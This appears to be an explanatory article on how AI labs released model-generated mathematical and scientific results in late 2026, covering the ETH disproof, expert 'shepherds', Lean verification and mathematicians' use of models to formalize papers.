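On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, one each in mathematics, computer science and physics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", which people still had to turn into understanding. For each result, OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who advise OpenAI on how to release the result and organize a group of people to study it.

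The mathematics result is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns shapes that contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. In the plane, such a shape can have zero area. The conjecture is that it must still have the full dimension of the space around it, so it can't be as thin as a curve in the plane or a surface in ordinary space. Hong Wang won a Fields Medal in 2026 partly for proving this in three dimensions, and OpenAI's proof covers every dimension. It uses new estimates of how waves spread over time. On the shepherds' advice, OpenAI released the model's proof and left mathematicians to organize their own study of it.

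The computer science result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). OpenAI released this manuscript too, but asked a designated group to study it. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists the members as Russell Impagliazzo, Mohan Paturi and Ryan Williams. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999.

OpenAI did not release the physics manuscript, which is about whether certain theories of particles and forces exist as mathematically consistent objects in four dimensions. These include quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet’s 3 More Math and Science Results*, the shepherds chose to withhold the model's text and write up the result themselves. AGMAI's complaint of 27 October about a delayed release was probably about this result,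 since OpenAI was holding back only this one of the three.

The shepherds did not vouch for the proofs before release. OpenAI had used Lean to check them. The computer scientists wrote in their letter to colleagues, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, that OpenAI had told them of a “claimed refutation” and planned to release the documents. They invited others to take part. Fortnow described verifying and studying the proof as work still to come.

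Pearl's report on the plan mentions no payment to the shepherds. Their groups could apply to the Simons Foundation to fund workshops or research time, but the universities that employ them are presumably paying for most of this work, as they do for refereeing.

The plan differs from the October release mainly in scale and in who was involved. OpenAI announced three results instead of 372, and readers of the ETH paper could turn to named experts. OpenAI also said it did not seek academic credit for what its internal models discover. But it again used its own GitHub repository and published model-written proofs before anyone outside the company had verified them.

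### Who gets to see a result first?

Many researchers disliked the plan. 凤凰网, relaying interviews by The Verge, reports that they took the results seriously but were tired of how OpenAI released them. Checking the proofs was already a lot of work, and they wanted everyone in the field to be able to help, so they asked why OpenAI was adding a barrier by choosing the experts itself. Brendan Hassett, a mathematician at Brown University, thought the Kakeya result looked well founded but had not checked the Lean proof.

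OpenAI conceded part of this, writing that choosing the first shepherds "creates asymmetry of information". A shepherd who learns a new method a few weeks early can start on the follow-up papers while other people are still working on a problem that has already been solved. This matters little if OpenAI releases the proof anyway, as it did for two of the three results, but a lot in physics, where nobody outside the group can check or use the argument.

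The physicists also have a reasonable case, since a paper by people who understand the result should be much easier to read than the October manuscripts. But they could release the model's text now and their own account later.

### What happened to the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The ETH result is the best example of what outsiders can do with an open release. The hypothesis concerns 3SAT, the logic problem from the Unique Games proof. With n variables there are 2ⁿ ways to choose true and false values, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as n grows. Faster methods take about 2^(cn) steps for some c below 1. The hypothesis was that no method can get c below some fixed positive number on the hardest formulas.

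OpenAI's manuscript gives a method whose exponent, ignoring constants, is n × log log n / √(log n). The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n, but this happens extremely slowly. Suppose the logarithms are to base 2 and the hidden constant is 1. With 65,536 variables, log n is 16 and log log n is 4, so the fraction is 1 and the method is no faster than trying every choice. The fraction reaches one half only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷. For comparison, the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The theorem therefore won't speed up any real computation, and it doesn't show that P equals NP.

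Disproving ETH undoes a lot of theory. Computer scientists had proved many theorems of the form "if ETH is true, this problem can't be solved quickly", for example about finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network. Those theorems no longer show anything about how hard the problems are, though the problems haven't become easy. The Unique Games result had the opposite effect because it proved something that other theorems had assumed.

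As with several October results, the Lean proof covers slightly less than the paper. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, Lean confirms an exponent with log log n squared. Under the same simplifying assumptions, that version beats brute force only with more than 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ variables. It still refutes the hypothesis, which is about what happens as n grows without limit. Anyone who needs the paper's sharper figure has to rely on the written proof.

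Popular AI also notes that reviewers must confirm that the code describes ordinary 3SAT and measures running time properly. This is harder than reading the nine lines of the zeta theorem, because the 3SAT statement depends on a formal model of a computer. If that model counted a search through all 2ⁿ choices as one step, a fast method would be trivial to find.

By 28 October, two days after the announcement, others had rebuilt the argument. Anthropic had released its own paper, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, with weaker bounds, to make the idea easier to follow. Fortnow hadn't verified OpenAI's proof but thought it was safe to assume that the hypothesis was “toast”, and he recommended starting with O'Donnell's version. Bernardo Subercaseaux had already pointed out a consequence for the question of how fast an ordinary computer can imitate one that guesses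 correctly.

By 7 November, several experts had written their own proofs that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false, which is a more demanding test than reading someone else's proof. The headline of a news report that day, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), was therefore too cautious. At the end of the month, Cook (2026) reported another, simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

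Neither O'Donnell nor Kintali was a named shepherd. For this result, publishing the proof worked faster than any selected group could have, but the circumstances were unusually favourable because the field is active, the theorem was famous, and a simpler proof turned out to exist. A manuscript about Lipschitz heights will attract far fewer volunteers.

### How later releases compare

| Release | What Lean had checked | What people outside the lab had done |
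|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, 6 October | Some code for about 40% of them | Nothing before release, and scattered reading and rewriting since |
| OpenAI's Kakeya and ETH results, 26 October | The main results, with a weaker bound for ETH | Written simpler ETH proofs within two days |
| OpenAI's physics result, 26 October | Not public | Begun a write-up, in a selected group |
| Anthropic's Riemann hypothesis proof, 20 November | The full theorem | Rerun the proof within a day |
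| Anthropic's lattice cryptography papers, 30 November | The proofs | Assessed the consequences by the end of that day |
| OpenAI's six topology papers, 4 December | One counterexample out of infinitely many claimed | Barely begun to read them |

The largest difference from 6 October is in the middle column. Labs now normally supply a Lean proof of at least the main theorem with a headline result. But there are only a handful of these results, and the October collection also had Lean proofs for many of its best-known results, so they don't show what a lab would do with another several hundred theorems at once.

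The cryptography papers had the most outside review around the time of release, because a mistaken reading could have led people to abandon sound encryption or to keep using encryption that no longer worked. Lattice cryptography is a family of encryption methods that should resist quantum computers. One of Anthropic's papers describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, while three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

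A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards but will probably improve. The assessment is dated November and the papers came out on the last day of that month, so the panel probably had the results before they were published. Lean could confirm that the proofs were right, but the panel had to judge whether banks should change their encryption.

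Outsiders confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but hardly anyone could have explained why the theorem was true. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, told the New York Times that it was “frankly completely outrageous” of Levent Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand.

Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage, disagreed with Conrad and asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He argued that Conrad was applying a standard from the days when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that Alpöge wasn't claiming credit in the traditional sense. Calegari compared Alpöge to someone taking a book off a library shelf so that everyone could start reading it, though he later agreed with a reader that this made Alpöge sound too passive.

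Calegari is right about a proof that anyone can recheck by computer, because people don't need to trust Alpöge to know that the theorem is true. His argument is much weaker for the October manuscripts without Lean code, because no author vouches for those proofs and no computer has checked them.

On the day Alpöge announced the result, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Alessandro Masullo's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis on his blog. Calegari did not object to Masullo making the work public, but thought Vakil's post was a bad idea because it implied an endorsement. Few people can check such a long unformalized proof themselves, so they still look at who is recommending it.

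Competition makes it harder for labs to delay publication. OpenAI and Anthropic released disproofs of ETH within two days of each other in October, and on the same day in November both released proofs that VP and VNP are different. If a lab spends a month preparing a readable paper, its rival may publish the theorem first. However, a second proof by a different model gives some protection against an error in the first.

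### Mathematicians who formalize their own papers

People outside the labs also use models to write Lean. In automatic formalization, or autoformalization, a person gives a model a written proof, which it turns into code with little further help. The model writes a piece, runs Lean, reads the error messages and tries again until the kernel accepts everything. In the semi-automatic version, a person also guides the definitions and theorem statements, which are the parts the kernel can't check for meaning.

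Taylor, who works on analysis, describes how quickly it became practical to formalize papers with language models. In autumn 2025 he took a course on Lean taught by his colleague Jaume de Dios Pont in Zürich, and he thinks he was probably the worst student in it. In February 2026 de Dios Pont suggested letting language models formalize their papers, and within a month they had formalized two. The code was very poor at first but improved greatly over the next nine months. More than a dozen people in their research community have now formalized papers this way.

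Taylor estimates that about ten hours of class time were enough for him to confirm later that a model had formalized his papers correctly. That is plausible because he already knew his own theorems and only had to learn how Lean expresses them. Ten hours would not have prepared him to judge a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture.

He also uses Lean while a paper is in progress. A paper of more than a hundred pages on differential equations may have five or six largely separate parts that must fit together at the end. Once Lean has accepted one part, the authors can take more risks with the next. If they want to change an assumption, they can rerun the code and see which steps fail, instead of rereading the whole paper.

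This arrangement is much better than the one behind the October collection, because the author understands the argument and can answer a referee's questions, while the computer checks for small errors such as a wrong sign. But it requires a subscription to one of the best models, so mathematicians depend on the same companies that compete with them to prove theorems.

### Should everything be formalized?

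In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support that goal but are deeply worried by calls to reach it as quickly as possible. The seven authors, all experienced Lean users, argue that formal code is worth little if nobody uses it.

One of their examples is a theorem by Maryna Viazovska about packing balls in eight dimensions. A team was already formalizing it when the company Math, Inc. produced its own version with AI in February. The team tried to clean up the AI-generated code, but this was more trouble than it was worth, so they threw it away and did the work properly, still with a lot of help from AI. The authors think Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days, probably has little lasting value either. Nobody seriously doubted those theorems, so confirming them wasn't worth much.

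The code could be valuable if other people could build on it, but that requires shared definitions. Suppose one model defines a network as a list of links, and another defines it as a rule that says whether any two points are linked. Both definitions are valid, but a theorem about the first doesn't apply to the second until someone proves that they match. In a library with thousands of private definitions, people would spend much of their time proving such matches. Mathlib's editors avoid this by insisting on common definitions, but that process is slow.

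Avigad and colleagues say that a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than none, because it could lead funders and departments to think the job is already done and so discourage people from doing it well. That is a real danger for well-established theorems. But the October manuscripts without Lean code would benefit from even ugly code that nobody reuses, because it would settle whether their main theorems are true. Avigad and colleagues accept that correctness mattered more for Navier–Stokes, where they found the written proof mostly incomprehensible.

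Google DeepMind is already using AI to formalize research papers. Its experimental collection, *Formal Papers*, shows statements from mathematics and computer science papers next to their Lean versions. Lean's kernel has accepted all the code without a `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. But Google DeepMind warns on the site that people still need to verify that the formal statements match the papers and that the code correctly states the major theorems it cites.

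A model can help with that comparison by explaining the code or pointing out a suspicious definition, but someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether the statement is the right one. People also have to agree on a shared library's definitions, which depend on how they want to use the theorems later.
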